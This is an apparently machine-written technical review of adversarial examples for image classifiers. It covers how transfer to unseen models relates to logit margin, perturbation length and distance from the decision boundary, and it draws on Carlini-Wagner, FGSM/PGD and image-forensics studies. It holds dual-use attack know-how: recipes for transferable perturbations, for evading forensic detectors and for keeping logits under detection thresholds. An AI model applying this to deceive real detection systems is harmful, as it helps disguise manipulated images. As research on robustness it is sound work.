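# Transferability of adversarial examples and distance from the decision boundary

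## Adversarial examples, transfer and the meanings of distance

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), shifting the pixels of a panda photograph by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record made the image classifier GoogLeNet label it a gibbon. Many adversarial examples also fool classifiers that were not used to make them, which researchers call transfer. A common view is that examples pushed well past the decision boundary of the model used to make them transfer more reliably than examples that barely cross it. Experimenters have measured distance past the boundary in several units that cannot be converted into one another, which is partly why their results disagree.

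### Scores, probabilities and the boundary

An image classifier takes a list of pixel values $x$ and computes one raw score for each class. These raw scores are the logits, $Z_i(x)$, and the model's label is the class with the highest one. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$F_i(x) = \frac{e^{Z_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j(x)}}$$

People read these numbers as probabilities, although nothing in the formula makes them accurate. The softmax keeps the classes in the same order, so it never changes the label. (The letters $Z$ and $F$ are those of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*.)

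The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the top two classes tie. In *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) instead define it as the set of points for which every neighbourhood contains two inputs with different labels.

Two numbers describe how firmly a model holds a wrong answer. If the model labels an adversarial example $x'$ as class $t$, the logit margin is

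$$m(x') = Z_t(x') - \max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x')$$

and the softmax margin is the same gap computed from $F$ instead of $Z$. Both are zero on the boundary and positive inside the region of class $t$.

The size of a change to an image also depends on how it is measured. The $L_2$ norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The two norms can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. In a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an $L_\infty$ length of 0.1 and an $L_2$ length of 2.8, while turning one black pixel white gives 1 in both. Carlini and Wagner note that neither norm perfectly matches human judgement of similarity.

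### A transfer attack, step by step

The attacker starts with a source model whose weights they can read, usually a network that does the same job as the victim model. An attacker without one can train a substitute on images and the victim's outputs for them. The attacker then takes an image that the source model labels correctly and computes which pixel changes would most disrupt that model's classification. This calculation does not use the victim's weights or gradients. The attacker applies the changes, sends the altered image to the victim and checks the label it returns.

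Researchers repeat this over many images and report a transfer rate, the share of examples made on the source model that also fool the victim. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) calls every image its methods produce "adversarial", even if the source model classifies it correctly. A rate computed over all such images is not comparable with one computed only over the images that the source model misclassifies.

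In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported transfer between networks with different layers, and even between networks trained on separate halves of the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues found it again with an attack that needs much less computation. Transfer matters for the security of private models because most attacks need gradients, which an attacker can't compute without access to the model. The attacker can instead compute gradients on another model and use the resulting adversarial examples against the private one.

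### Two kinds of attack

The cheap attack is the fast gradient sign method. Let $J(x,y)$ be the model's training loss for image $x$ with true class $y$; in the usual case it is $-\log F_y(x)$, which grows as the model gives the true class less probability. For a small change $\eta$, the loss moves by roughly $\eta \cdot \nabla_x J$. If no pixel may move by more than $\epsilon$, that product is greatest when every pixel moves the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

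$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget in the $L_\infty$ norm. The changes add up across pixels. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m_w$, a score can shift by $\epsilon m_w n$, which is large for an image with many pixels even when $\epsilon$ is tiny. With a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues got a small neural network to mislabel 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Such high confidence indicates that the single step did much more than barely change the label.

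Kurakin and colleagues replaced the one large step with many small ones and recomputed the gradient after each:

$$x'_0 = x, \qquad x'_{N+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big\{ x'_N + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x'_N, y)\big) \Big\}$$

The clipping function keeps each pixel within $\epsilon$ of its original value and inside the legal range. On pixel values from 0 to 255, they set the step $\alpha$ to 1 and the number of steps to the smaller of $\epsilon+4$ and $1.25\epsilon$, so that an example could reach the edge of the permitted region. With $\epsilon = 16$, this rule gave 20 steps. Later papers mostly run this procedure, or a close variant, under the name projected gradient descent (PGD).

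They also compared the methods on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes, using the Inception v3 network. The one-step method halved the accuracy even at the smallest budgets, but larger budgets barely lowered it further until $\epsilon$ passed 32. The iterative methods fooled the network more often and with finer changes, although the basic version shown above stopped improving at budgets of around 48.

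Both formulas belong to the family of maximum-confidence attacks, which make the source model as wrong as possible within a fixed budget. Szegedy and colleagues had posed the opposite problem, a minimum-distance attack:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = t, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^n$$

where $f$ is the model's label and $t$ a wrong class chosen in advance. An attack with a chosen class is targeted; an untargeted attack accepts any wrong class. An exact solution has to sit at the very edge of the wrong region, since an example any deeper could be shortened and still succeed. Szegedy and colleagues could only approximate it, by minimising a weighted sum of length and loss and searching over the weight. *DeepFool* (2015) gives a quicker method that treats the model as linear around the current point and steps to the nearest boundary; for a truly linear model that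 step lands exactly on the tie, and the attacker needs one more nudge to change the label. The survey by Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples*, draws much the same line between the two families, under the names "optimized" and "constraint" perturbation.

An attack's name does not always identify its family, because the same method can be run with different stopping rules. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) describes the iterative method of Kurakin and colleagues as stopping at the first step that changes the label. With this rule, it produces examples just past the decision boundary, and $\epsilon$ only caps the size of the perturbation. If the method instead continues until it uses the full perturbation budget, the attacker can use $\epsilon$ to influence how far past the boundary an example goes, as *Exploiting epistemic uncertainty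 of the deep learning models to generate adversarial samples* (2021) describes.

Raising $J$ is also not quite the same as raising the logit margin. The loss increases as the probability of the true class falls, whether or not one wrong class scores well above the others. An untargeted example can therefore have a very large loss and a logit margin close to zero, if the two highest logits belong to wrong classes and are almost equal.

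### Distance from the boundary

The distance from the boundary at a point is the radius of the largest ball around that point in which the model's answer stays the same. Equivalently, it is the length of the shortest change that would alter the answer:

$$d(x) = \min \big\{ \|r\| : r \text{ brings } x + r \text{ to a tie for the top class} \big\}$$

*Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018) uses this definition for each pair of classes. For an adversarial example, the ball is centred on the altered image, and the nearest boundary may lead into another wrong class rather than back towards the original image. Crossing that boundary would make a targeted attack fail, but it hardly matters to an untargeted attacker, who cares only about the distance back to the correct region.

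The exact distance from a point to a deep network's decision boundary is intractable to compute, as *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) points out. One substitute is the distance an attack has to move the point to change the network's prediction. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) tracks this distance through training, measuring the length of DeepFool's change in both norms and discarding failed attempts. A successful attack shows only that the boundary can be crossed at that distance, and a shorter crossing may exist, so Burfitt and colleagues treat the measured distance as an upper bound.

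The other option is a formula. Near $x$ the logit margin behaves roughly like a straight line, $m(x+r) \approx m(x) + \nabla m(x) \cdot r$. The most that a change of given length can take off it is that length times a norm of the gradient, and the tie comes when the margin reaches zero:

$$d(x) \approx \frac{m(x)}{\|\nabla m(x)\|_q}$$

The denominator uses the dual of the norm that measures distance, so $L_2$ distance requires the $L_2$ norm of the gradient, and $L_\infty$ distance requires the $L_1$ norm (the sum of absolute values). The formula is exact for a linear model with two classes if we ignore the limits on pixel values. With more classes, one has to compute the ratio for each rival class and keep the smallest, as *DeepFool* does, because the class with the second-highest score does not always have the nearest boundary. Suppose one rival trails by 2 and the gradient of that gap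 has length 1, while another trails by 3 and the gradient of its gap has length 3. The boundary with the first rival is at distance 2, and the boundary with the second is at distance 1.

The estimate breaks down when the network bends between the point and the boundary. *Neural Expansion* (2026) derives an exact version for travel along one stated direction, which in simplified notation is

$$\text{distance along the direction} = \frac{g + \rho}{s}$$

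Here $g$ is the gap between the current class and the rival it eventually ties with, $s$ is the rate at which that gap starts to close, and $\rho$ is the remainder that the straight-line approximation leaves out. Dropping $\rho$ gives the first-order estimate. This estimate is close when $\rho$ is small relative to $g$, but if $\rho$ equals $-g/2$, the boundary is at half the estimated distance.

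The typical size of the remainder is somewhat disputed. Goodfellow and colleagues plotted the ten logits of one digit image against $\epsilon$ and found lines that were "conspicuously piecewise linear", with the wrong label stable over a wide range of $\epsilon$. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) provides contrary evidence. It computed exactly where a network switches from one linear piece to the next, and found that images and their fast-gradient-sign counterparts lie on different pieces, with significantly more non-linearity along the attack direction than along a random one. The two observations are compatible, since a function made of linear pieces can still curve overall. But the gradient at the original image is then a weak guide to the network's behavior at the adversarial one, and people apply the formula along attack directions.

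A second failure occurs in flat regions, where the gradient of the margin is nearly zero and the ratio becomes too large to be informative. Measuring distance by attack has a related weakness. In networks trained long past their best test performance, Burfitt and colleagues found that the gradient of the loss often vanished at points not close to the boundary, sometimes rounding to exactly zero. An attack that follows the loss cannot get started from such points. This is a problem for studying transfer, because the examples of most interest are those furthest from the boundary.

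### Why neither margin is a distance

Doubling every logit of a model changes neither the images' labels nor the decision boundary, because the highest logit stays highest and ties remain ties. It does, however, double the logit margins. For example, suppose a two-class model gives an input logits of 3 and 1, and the gradient of the gap between them has an $L_2$ length of 4. Doubling the logits raises the gap from 2 to 4 and the gradient's length from 4 to 8, so the first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary, which is the gap divided by the gradient's length, stays at 0.5.

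| | Original model | Every logit doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 2 | 4 |
| Softmax margin | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Gradient length of the logit margin | 4 | 8 |
| Estimated distance from the boundary | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The doubling cancels in the estimated distance because it multiplies the numerator and the denominator alike. Nothing cancels it in the margins.

Changes of scale like this occur in practice. Defensive distillation, the defence that Carlini and Wagner set out to break, divides the logits by a constant during training to smooth the softmax. That division alone changes every softmax margin without changing any label. Two networks that agree on every image can therefore have quite different margins, and a margin of 20 need not correspond to the same distance from the boundary in both. Within a single fixed network the scale is constant, so a larger margin is some evidence of a greater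 distance, but not proof, because the gradient's length varies from one input to the next.

The softmax margin also saturates. With two classes it equals $\tanh(m/2)$, where $m$ is the logit margin. It is already 0.9999 at a logit margin of 10, and increasing the logit margin to 20 adds only about 0.0001. An experimenter who records confidence as a probability will therefore see almost no difference between high-confidence examples whose logit margins differ widely.

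### Three versions of the claim

Serban, Poll and Visser (2020) summarize the literature in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*. They write that different learning algorithms arrive at similar representations of the input space, so an example that leaves the correct region "with sufficient distance from the boundaries" would almost certainly transfer. They add that reaching a chosen wrong class on another model is harder. They don't give a unit for "distance", and the claim about transfer has at least three different meanings depending on the unit.

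One claim is that a longer perturbation transfers better. In an early test, Szegedy and colleagues made minimum-distance examples on a small digit network, with an average root-mean-square change of about 0.06 per pixel. These caused 26.2% errors on a network with different layer sizes and 5.9% on one trained on the other half of the data. When they scaled the same changes up to 0.1, the errors rose to 98% and 43%. Random noise of that size caused under 3%, so the direction of the change mattered as well as its length. This fits Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that a perturbation only needs to point partly along a model's loss gradient and be large enough. Without a limit on $\epsilon$, the claim becomes trivial, because at a budget of 128 out of 255 the one-step method produces images that people cannot recognise either.

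Another claim is that adversarial examples transfer better when the source model misclassifies them with higher confidence, measured by the logit margin or the softmax margin. Attackers can raise this confidence directly, for instance through kappa, the parameter in the Carlini-Wagner attack that sets a minimum logit margin.

The last claim is that adversarial examples with greater geometric depth transfer better, where depth is $d(x')$, the radius of the ball around the adversarial example itself. This claim has the simplest rationale of the versions. If the victim's boundary runs close to the source's, an example whose ball has a radius larger than the gap between the two boundaries should be on the wrong side of both.

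Length and depth constrain each other in one direction only. Every point within $d(x)$ of the original image has the correct label, and every point within $d(x')$ of the adversarial example has the wrong one. The two balls cannot overlap, so, with all lengths in the same norm,

$$d(x) + d(x') \leq \|x' - x\|$$

An attacker with budget $\epsilon$ can therefore reach a depth of at most $\epsilon - d(x)$ past the boundary, so greater depth requires a longer perturbation. The reverse does not hold, since a long perturbation may cross the boundary and then run alongside it without gaining depth. Confidence has no such bound, because rescaling the logits changes it without moving the boundary. Szegedy and colleagues probably increased length, depth and confidence together when they stretched their examples, so the jump in errors cannot show which of the three caused it. To attribute the errors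 to depth, an experimenter has to measure it and compare examples of equal length.

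## Raising the attack's confidence on digit classifiers and image-forensics detectors

Several research groups have tested whether adversarial examples transfer better when the source model misclassifies them more confidently. They made the attack reach a chosen logit margin, raised that margin in steps, and counted how many of the resulting images fooled a victim model. Transfer nearly always increased, but the perturbations also got larger, which makes the results harder to interpret.

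### The Carlini-Wagner attack and kappa

Carlini and Wagner built a margin setting into a targeted attack. In its $L_2$ version the attack solves

$$\text{minimise over } w: \quad \|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x'), \qquad x' = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w) + 1\big)$$

$$f(x') = \max\Big( \max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa \Big)$$

The first term, the squared length of the perturbation, keeps the altered image $x'$ close to the original $x$. The attack adjusts $w$ instead of the pixels because the hyperbolic tangent always lies between −1 and 1, which keeps every pixel of $x'$ between 0 and 1.

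The function $f$ is the negative of the logit margin, cut off at $-\kappa$. It falls as the logit of the target class $t$ rises relative to those of the other classes, and becomes flat once the margin reaches $\kappa$. Beyond that point, the attack can lower its objective only by shortening the perturbation, which moves the image back towards the original. The constant $c$ sets how much extra length the attack trades for margin, and a binary search finds a suitable value.

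This is a minimum-distance attack when kappa is 0. Setting kappa to 20 makes it search for the smallest perturbation that puts the target class 20 units ahead of every other class.

Carlini and Wagner chose logits for $f$ after comparing seven candidate functions, some using the softmax probabilities or the training loss. The best and worst differed in quality by a factor of three. The training loss, which earlier attacks had mostly used, was the worst. To explain this, they took the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10 (a set of small colour photographs in ten classes) and moved in a straight line from each image to its adversarial version. The logit of the target class changed almost linearly along the way, with a correlation above 0.9.

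If the logit follows a straight line, the probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat around the original image and steep near the boundary. For one function of this kind, the average gradient was about $2^{-20}$ at the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example. A value of $c$ large enough to get the attack moving makes it overshoot later, so no single value suits both ends of the path.

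The near-linear logit also suggests that each extra unit of margin requires about the same extra perturbation length. This is only a rough guide because the correlation describes one logit, while the margin also depends on the highest logit among the other classes. Carlini and Wagner also ran their main attacks with kappa at 0, so the path they measured probably stopped at the boundary and wouldn't show how the logits behave deeper inside the wrong region.

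A larger kappa always requires a longer perturbation, whatever the shape of the curve. The shortest perturbation that reaches a margin of 20 defines a straight line from the original image to the altered one. Along that line, the margin starts below zero, because the model labels the original correctly, and ends at 20, so it must pass 10 at a point closer to the original. The shortest perturbation with a margin of 10 is therefore strictly shorter than the shortest one with a margin of 20.

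### Two digit classifiers and a distilled one

To test transfer, Carlini and Wagner trained two networks, each on half of the MNIST training data. They made adversarial examples on one network, raising kappa from 0 to 40, and tried them on the other. The transfer rate rose roughly linearly up to a kappa of about 20 and then levelled off near 100%.

They repeated the test with a victim trained by defensive distillation, a defence that had looked very strong. It had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Distillation works as follows:

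1. The defender trains a first network, the teacher, and divides its logits by a constant $T$, called the temperature, before the softmax.
2. The defender runs the teacher over the training images, still at temperature $T$, and records its probabilities. A handwritten seven might get 80% for "seven" and 20% for "one".
3. A second network of the same shape learns from these probabilities instead of the ordinary labels, again at temperature $T$.
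4. In use, the second network runs with $T$ set to 1.

Training with $T = 100$ pushes the second network toward logits about 100 times larger, to compensate for the division by $T$. Carlini and Wagner measured an average $L_1$ norm of the logits of 5.8 on the ordinary network and 482 on the distilled one. When the defender removes the division, the larger logits saturate the softmax, and its gradient usually rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, so attacks that follow this gradient usually can't find a direction in which to change the input.

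The Carlini-Wagner attack uses the logits directly, and it fooled the distilled network on every image. Examples made on an ordinary network also fooled the distilled network, but the transfer rate reached 100% only when the confidence parameter, kappa, was 40, twice the value needed against an ordinary target network.

Carlini and Wagner don't explain the doubling. The distilled network's inflated logits can't be the direct cause, because the attack measures kappa on the source model and the victim's label depends only on which of its logits is highest. One possible explanation is that the distilled network's boundary is further from the images. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the networks directly, the average $L_2$ length of a perturbation on MNIST was 1.76 for the ordinary network and 2.2 for the distilled one. This 25% difference may explain part of the doubling of the margin, but it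 doesn't obviously explain all of it.

They also gave no perturbation lengths for the different values of kappa. The lengths must have grown with kappa, and when Szegedy and colleagues lengthened their digit perturbations without any margin setting, errors on the other networks also rose steeply. The MNIST curve therefore shows that raising kappa is an effective way to make transferable examples, but not whether the margin itself caused the increase in transfer.

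### Forensic detectors that seemed to resist transfer

Image-forensics detectors classify pictures as manipulated or untouched. An attacker who has edited a photograph wants the detector to label it as untouched, but usually has no access to the detector's weights. Early evidence suggested that adversarial examples transferred poorly between these detectors.

Barni, Kallas and colleagues (2018), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples Against CNN-Based Image Forensics*, attacked detectors for median filtering, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, and for shrinking an image to 80% of its size. The source and victim networks differed in training data, architecture, or both. The training data came from RAISE, a collection of camera photographs, or VISION, a collection taken with phones and tablets. The source was always BSnet, which has three convolutional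 layers, and the victim was either BSnet or a network with nine.

Barni and colleagues ran the iterative sign method of Kurakin and colleagues, set to stop as soon as the label changed, and a second attack, JSMA, which changes a few pixels by large amounts. Each attack had a weaker and a stronger setting. Both attacks fooled the source model almost every time. But in 26 of the 32 combinations, fewer than 20% of the examples fooled the victim, and they concluded that adversarial examples in forensics generally don't transfer.

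The six exceptions all came from the stronger settings, five of them from the sign method:

| Detector and mismatch | Transfer, weaker setting | Transfer, stronger setting |
|---|---|---|
| Median filtering, RAISE to VISION | 4% | 85% |
| Median filtering, VISION to RAISE | 7% | 94% |
| Median filtering, deeper victim | 18% | 82% |
| Median filtering, deeper victim and other data | 1% | 80% |
| Resizing, RAISE to VISION | 5% | 69% |
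| Resizing, VISION to RAISE | 0% | 0.2% |
| Resizing, deeper victim | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Resizing, deeper victim and other data | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The smallest step the attack could take was 0.1% of the brightness range in the weaker setting and 1% in the stronger one. On a scale of 0 to 255, the largest change to any pixel averaged about 0.27 levels in the weaker setting and 2.55 in the stronger one. Both are about one step, so the attack usually seems to have changed the label with its first step. If so, the perturbations in the stronger setting were roughly ten times as large as they needed to be, in much the same direction as the weaker ones. Against median-filtering detectors, this overshoot made the attack mostly succeed, whereas it had mostly failed in the weaker setting.

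Barni and colleagues noticed that overshooting the boundary left visible artefacts at the stronger setting, especially in smooth areas of the image. It also didn't improve transfer for three of the four resizing pairs. Resizing examples made on the RAISE network fooled the VISION network 69% of the time, but those made on the VISION network almost never fooled the RAISE network, so the closeness of the two boundaries can't fully explain whether examples transfer.

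### Raising the margin on forensic detectors

In *Increased-confidence Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Counter-Forensics*, Li, Tondi and colleagues (2020) first tried to control attack strength by letting the attack run until the image had degraded by a fixed amount. This didn't work well because a more degraded image was not reliably a stronger adversarial example. They then ran the attack until the logit of the wrong class exceeded the logit of the correct class by more than a required margin, and counted the attack as a failure if it never reached that margin.

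Li and colleagues added this rule to four attacks, including Carlini and Wagner's. That attack already had kappa, but they found that a standard implementation doesn't always reach the requested value. They also added a third task, detecting faint random noise, and a third network, VGG-16, a common photo classifier with 13 convolutional layers. Each test used 500 manipulated image patches that the attacker wanted to pass off as originals.

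They reported image quality as the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

$$\text{PSNR} = 20 \log_{10} \frac{255}{\text{root-mean-square change per pixel}}$$

A higher PSNR means a smaller change. At 40 dB the typical pixel differs from the original by 2.55 brightness levels out of 255, and at 30 dB by about 8. For images of a fixed size, PSNR is determined by the $L_2$ length of the perturbation, and a drop of 20 dB means the perturbation is ten times as long.

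These are some of the results for the Carlini-Wagner attack. BC+net is the deeper network with nine convolutional layers.

| Task, source and victim | Required margin | Transfer rate | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median filtering, VGG-16 to BSnet, same data | 0 | 8.4% | 69.1 |
| | 12 | 50.6% | 54.6 |
| | 13 | 91.2% | 48.1 |
| Noise, BSnet to BSnet, different data | 0 | 0.2% | 65.0 |
| | 20 | 12.2% | 54.4 |
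| | 40 | 95.4% | 45.5 |
| Resizing, BSnet to BC+net, same data | 0 | 0.4% | 68.3 |
| | 50 | 82.4% | 45.9 |
| | 80 | 85.2% | 39.3 |
| | 100 | 80.4% | 34.0 |
| Resizing, BSnet to BC+net, different data | 0 | 0.8% | 73.3 |
| | 400 | 17.0% | 33.6 |

Li and colleagues concluded that a larger margin makes the attacks transfer in most cases, with success above 80% and PSNR above 30 dB. This is fair if the attacker can pick the best of the four attacks for each pairing, since at least one of them passed 80% in nine of the twelve pairings they tabulated. The Carlini-Wagner attack by itself passed 80% in six. The three pairings in which no attack reached 80% all involved resizing.

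The perturbation grew along with the margin in all of these tests. In the first group of rows, PSNR fell by 21 dB as the margin rose from 0 to 13, so the perturbation became about eleven times as long. In the last step, the margin rose by only 8%, from 12 to 13, but the perturbation roughly doubled in length and transfer went from 51% to 91%. On VGG-16 the margin had apparently almost stopped growing with distance, and the transfer rate tracked the perturbation's length far better than the margin.

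That network also needed a margin of 13 to reach a success rate that took BSnet margins of 40 or more on other tasks, so the two networks' logits are probably on different scales.

Li and colleagues ran several attacks, so their results can be compared at about the same PSNR but different margins. On median filtering, with VGG-16 as the source and BSnet as the victim, the Carlini-Wagner attack with a margin of 13 and the iterative sign method with a margin of 12 both ended at about 48 dB. The Carlini-Wagner attack transferred 91% of the time and the iterative sign method 71%, so the larger margin went with more transfer. The opposite happened in a resizing test, where the source and victim were both BSnet but trained on different data, and two attacks ended at about 46 dB. The Carlini-Wagner attack with a margin of 50 transferred 39% of the time, while projected gradient descent with a margin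 of 40 transferred 54%.

These comparisons are imperfect because the attacks also differ in how they spread the perturbation over the pixels. But they suggest that neither the margin nor the length of the perturbation alone determines whether an adversarial example transfers.

A larger margin did not always improve transfer. In the resizing test from BSnet to BC+net on the same data, 24 fewer of the 500 images transferred when the margin was raised from 80 to 100. Li and colleagues suggest that some images moved so far that they crossed the victim's boundary a second time, so the victim classified them correctly again while the source model still misclassified them. With BC+net as the source and BSnet as the victim, transfer on resizing did not rise above about 20%. They attribute this to gradients that had almost vanished, which would leave the attack without a useful direction to move images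 farther past the boundary.

They also compared their rule with DI²-FGSM, an attack that randomly resizes and pads the image at each step so that the perturbation doesn't fit one model too closely. DI²-FGSM usually needed more distortion for similar transfer. The difference was largest on noise detection across datasets, where DI²-FGSM reached 21% at 37 dB and the margin rule reached between 88% and 95% at 41 to 46 dB. But a large margin isn't the only way to get transfer, even among these detectors. On resizing between two BSnets, DI²-FGSM reached 80% at 41 dB, compared with at most 67% for the margin rule at a similar PSNR.

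### The same kappa after different training

In *TREND*, Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020) repeated the kappa test on photographs. They trained ten copies of each network on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, and started each copy from different random weights. They used each copy as the source for attacks on the other nine. They counted only images that both source and victim labelled correctly before the attack, so that the victim's ordinary mistakes would not count as transfer.

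They also trained the networks with two different optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights during training. One was stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and the other was Adam. The choice turned out to matter a lot. These are the CIFAR-10 results for two of the architectures:

| Network and optimiser | Transfer, kappa 0 | Transfer, kappa 30 | $L_2$ length, kappa 0 | $L_2$ length, kappa 30 |
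|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, SGD | 3.9% | 82.9% | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| ResNet18, Adam | 3.1% | 25.1% | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| VGG11 with batch normalisation, SGD | 3.4% | 86.8% | 0.24 | 1.04 |
| VGG11 with batch normalisation, Adam | 1.4% | 8.5% | 0.20 | 0.46 |

For the SGD networks this agrees with the MNIST result. Examples made with kappa at 0 were nearly useless against another copy of the same network, and those made with kappa at 30 usually worked. On CIFAR-100 the same increase in kappa raised transfer from 4.5% to 83% for ResNet18, but only from 3.7% to 47% for the VGG network. Ravikumar and colleagues note that the improvement requires a larger perturbation. For the SGD networks in the table, the perturbation was four to six times as long.

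The same kappa had much less effect on the Adam networks, where the perturbations only about doubled in length. This is most likely because the logits of these networks change faster across the input space, so an attack can gain 30 units of margin without moving far. Ravikumar and colleagues don't test this explanation, but another of their experiments supports it.

That experiment used projected gradient descent with a fixed budget of 8/255 per pixel, which gave perturbations with an $L_2$ length of about 1.4 to 1.5 on all four kinds of network. Transfer between the Adam-trained ResNets was 98%, compared with 25% for the Carlini-Wagner examples, and transfer between the Adam-trained VGG networks was 49%, compared with 8.5%. The Adam-trained networks were therefore quite vulnerable to transferred examples when the perturbation was long enough, but a kappa of 30 had not made the Carlini-Wagner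 perturbations long enough.

The results across optimisers fit this too. With kappa at 30, examples made on SGD-trained ResNets fooled Adam-trained ones 88% of the time, and the reverse worked only 15% of the time. With projected gradient descent the two directions gave 92% and 95%. Much of what looks like an asymmetry between the networks at a fixed kappa seems to come from a difference in perturbation length. An attacker who copies a kappa value from one source model to another may get a much weaker attack without noticing, because the margin will look just as good. (On ImageNet, Ravikumar and colleagues saw transfer between architectures drop considerably, most of all for this attack.)

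### Rounding, compression and photographs

An adversarial example may also have to work after being saved as an image file, before it reaches the victim model. The attacks compute pixel values as continuous numbers, but an ordinary image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the values must be rounded. Rounding matters little when the changes are large, and Carlini and Wagner remark that it rarely affects the fast gradient sign method when that method shifts pixels by 10% of the brightness range. Their own attacks made much smaller changes, which rounding weakened slightly. Where necessary, they restored the attack's effectiveness with a search that changed one pixel at a time, and this search never failed.

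The forensics figures suggest that a minimum-distance example may not survive being saved. Tests with a required margin of 0 typically gave a PSNR of 70 dB, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 0.08 of a brightness level. If that change is spread over the whole image, rounding to whole levels when the image is saved removes most of it. The median-filtering examples with a margin of 13 had a PSNR of 48 dB, a change of about one level, and much of that would remain after rounding. Extra margin therefore probably helps an example survive being saved, though mainly because the perturbation is larger.

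Barni and colleagues repeated their experiments with rounded images and found that rounding had little effect on transfer but weakened the attack on the source model more. The small effect on transfer is not very surprising. Their weaker examples, with changes of about a quarter of a level, had hardly transferred even before rounding, and changes of two and a half levels mostly survive it.

Ravikumar and colleagues rounded much more coarsely, training victims on images with only one or two bits per colour channel, so that each channel had two or four possible values. Few examples transferred to these victims, even with kappa at 30. Moving from full precision to one bit improved accuracy under attack by about 9% on CIFAR-10. Some of this resistance may come from the rounding erasing the perturbation, and some from the networks learning different boundaries because they trained on coarse images.

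Defenders can detect some adversarial examples by checking whether processing the image changes the classifier's output. The survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes feature squeezing, which classifies an image twice, once as received and once after reducing its colour depth or smoothing it. If the two sets of probabilities differ by more than a threshold, the detector rejects the image. The method caught examples from several attacks, including DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, when the attacker didn't know about the defence. An example far enough past the decision boundary to keep its wrong label after squeezing should be harder to detect this way.

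However, high confidence doesn't guarantee that an adversarial example will still fool the network after the image is altered. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images, photographed them with a phone and classified the photographs. Examples from the one-step method stayed misclassified more often than examples from the iterative methods. The iterative examples did no better when they restricted the test to images that the network had misclassified with high confidence. They suspected that iterative attacks reach very high confidence through subtle adjustments that a camera doesn't preserve. In their tests on digital images, JPEG compression, blur and noise destroyed more examples than changes in brightness or contrast did, and the one-step examples again stayed misclassified most often.

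### Detecting extreme logits

Very confident adversarial examples can also be easier to detect. Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, call an example over-optimised if the attack keeps raising its logits after the softmax probability has reached 100%. They show three altered versions of a photograph of an arctic fox, all of which the network ResNet-50 labels "radio" with a confidence of 1. But their logits differ enormously and can be far higher than those of any real photograph.

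Their detector is simple. For each class, it takes the highest logit of every training image that the model classifies correctly, and it computes the 75th percentile $Q_3$ and the interquartile range IQR, which is the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. It then flags any image whose highest logit exceeds

$$Q_3 + k \cdot \text{IQR}$$

With $k = 3$, the rule wrongly flagged at most 0.07% of genuine images. Depending on the dataset and network, a $k$ between 2.2 and 4.9 was enough to avoid flagging any. The defender only has to compute the thresholds once.

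To test the rule, Ozbulak and colleagues generated up to 5,000 adversarial examples per dataset and recorded the highest logit that any of them reached for each class. They then calculated how much of the range from zero to that maximum lay above the threshold. The average was 26% for MNIST, 68% for CIFAR-10, and between 75% and 89% for three ImageNet networks. They describe these figures as the approximate proportion of adversarial examples detected, which is generous because the formula measures a range of logit values, not how many examples fall in it. An attack that usually stops early could evade detection nearly every time, even when the figure is 89%.

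They acknowledge the main objection, which is that an attacker who knows about the rule can cap the logits and stay below the threshold. They therefore propose the rule only as a simple first check before a more complex defence. The Carlini-Wagner objective makes it fairly natural to limit confidence, because it stops rewarding extra margin once the margin reaches kappa. But kappa limits a difference between logits, while the detector looks at the highest logit, so the attacker would still have to check that value separately.

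Wiyatno and colleagues describe an earlier, related detector with a similar weakness. It compares an image's logits with those of training images from the same class and rejects images that lie far from all of them. It worked especially well against an iterative attack that continued for a fixed number of steps instead of stopping at the boundary. Carlini and Wagner then evaded it by adding a term to their objective that keeps the logits in a region where training images are common.

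Examples that barely cross the boundary may instead be detected because the model's confidence in them is too low. Another detector in the same survey looks for softmax probabilities unusually close to uniform, since models tend to be confident about normal images. Wiyatno and colleagues think it probably only works against attacks that stop as soon as the label changes. An attacker facing both kinds of detector would want to keep the margin within the range typical for the predicted class, instead of making it as large as possible.

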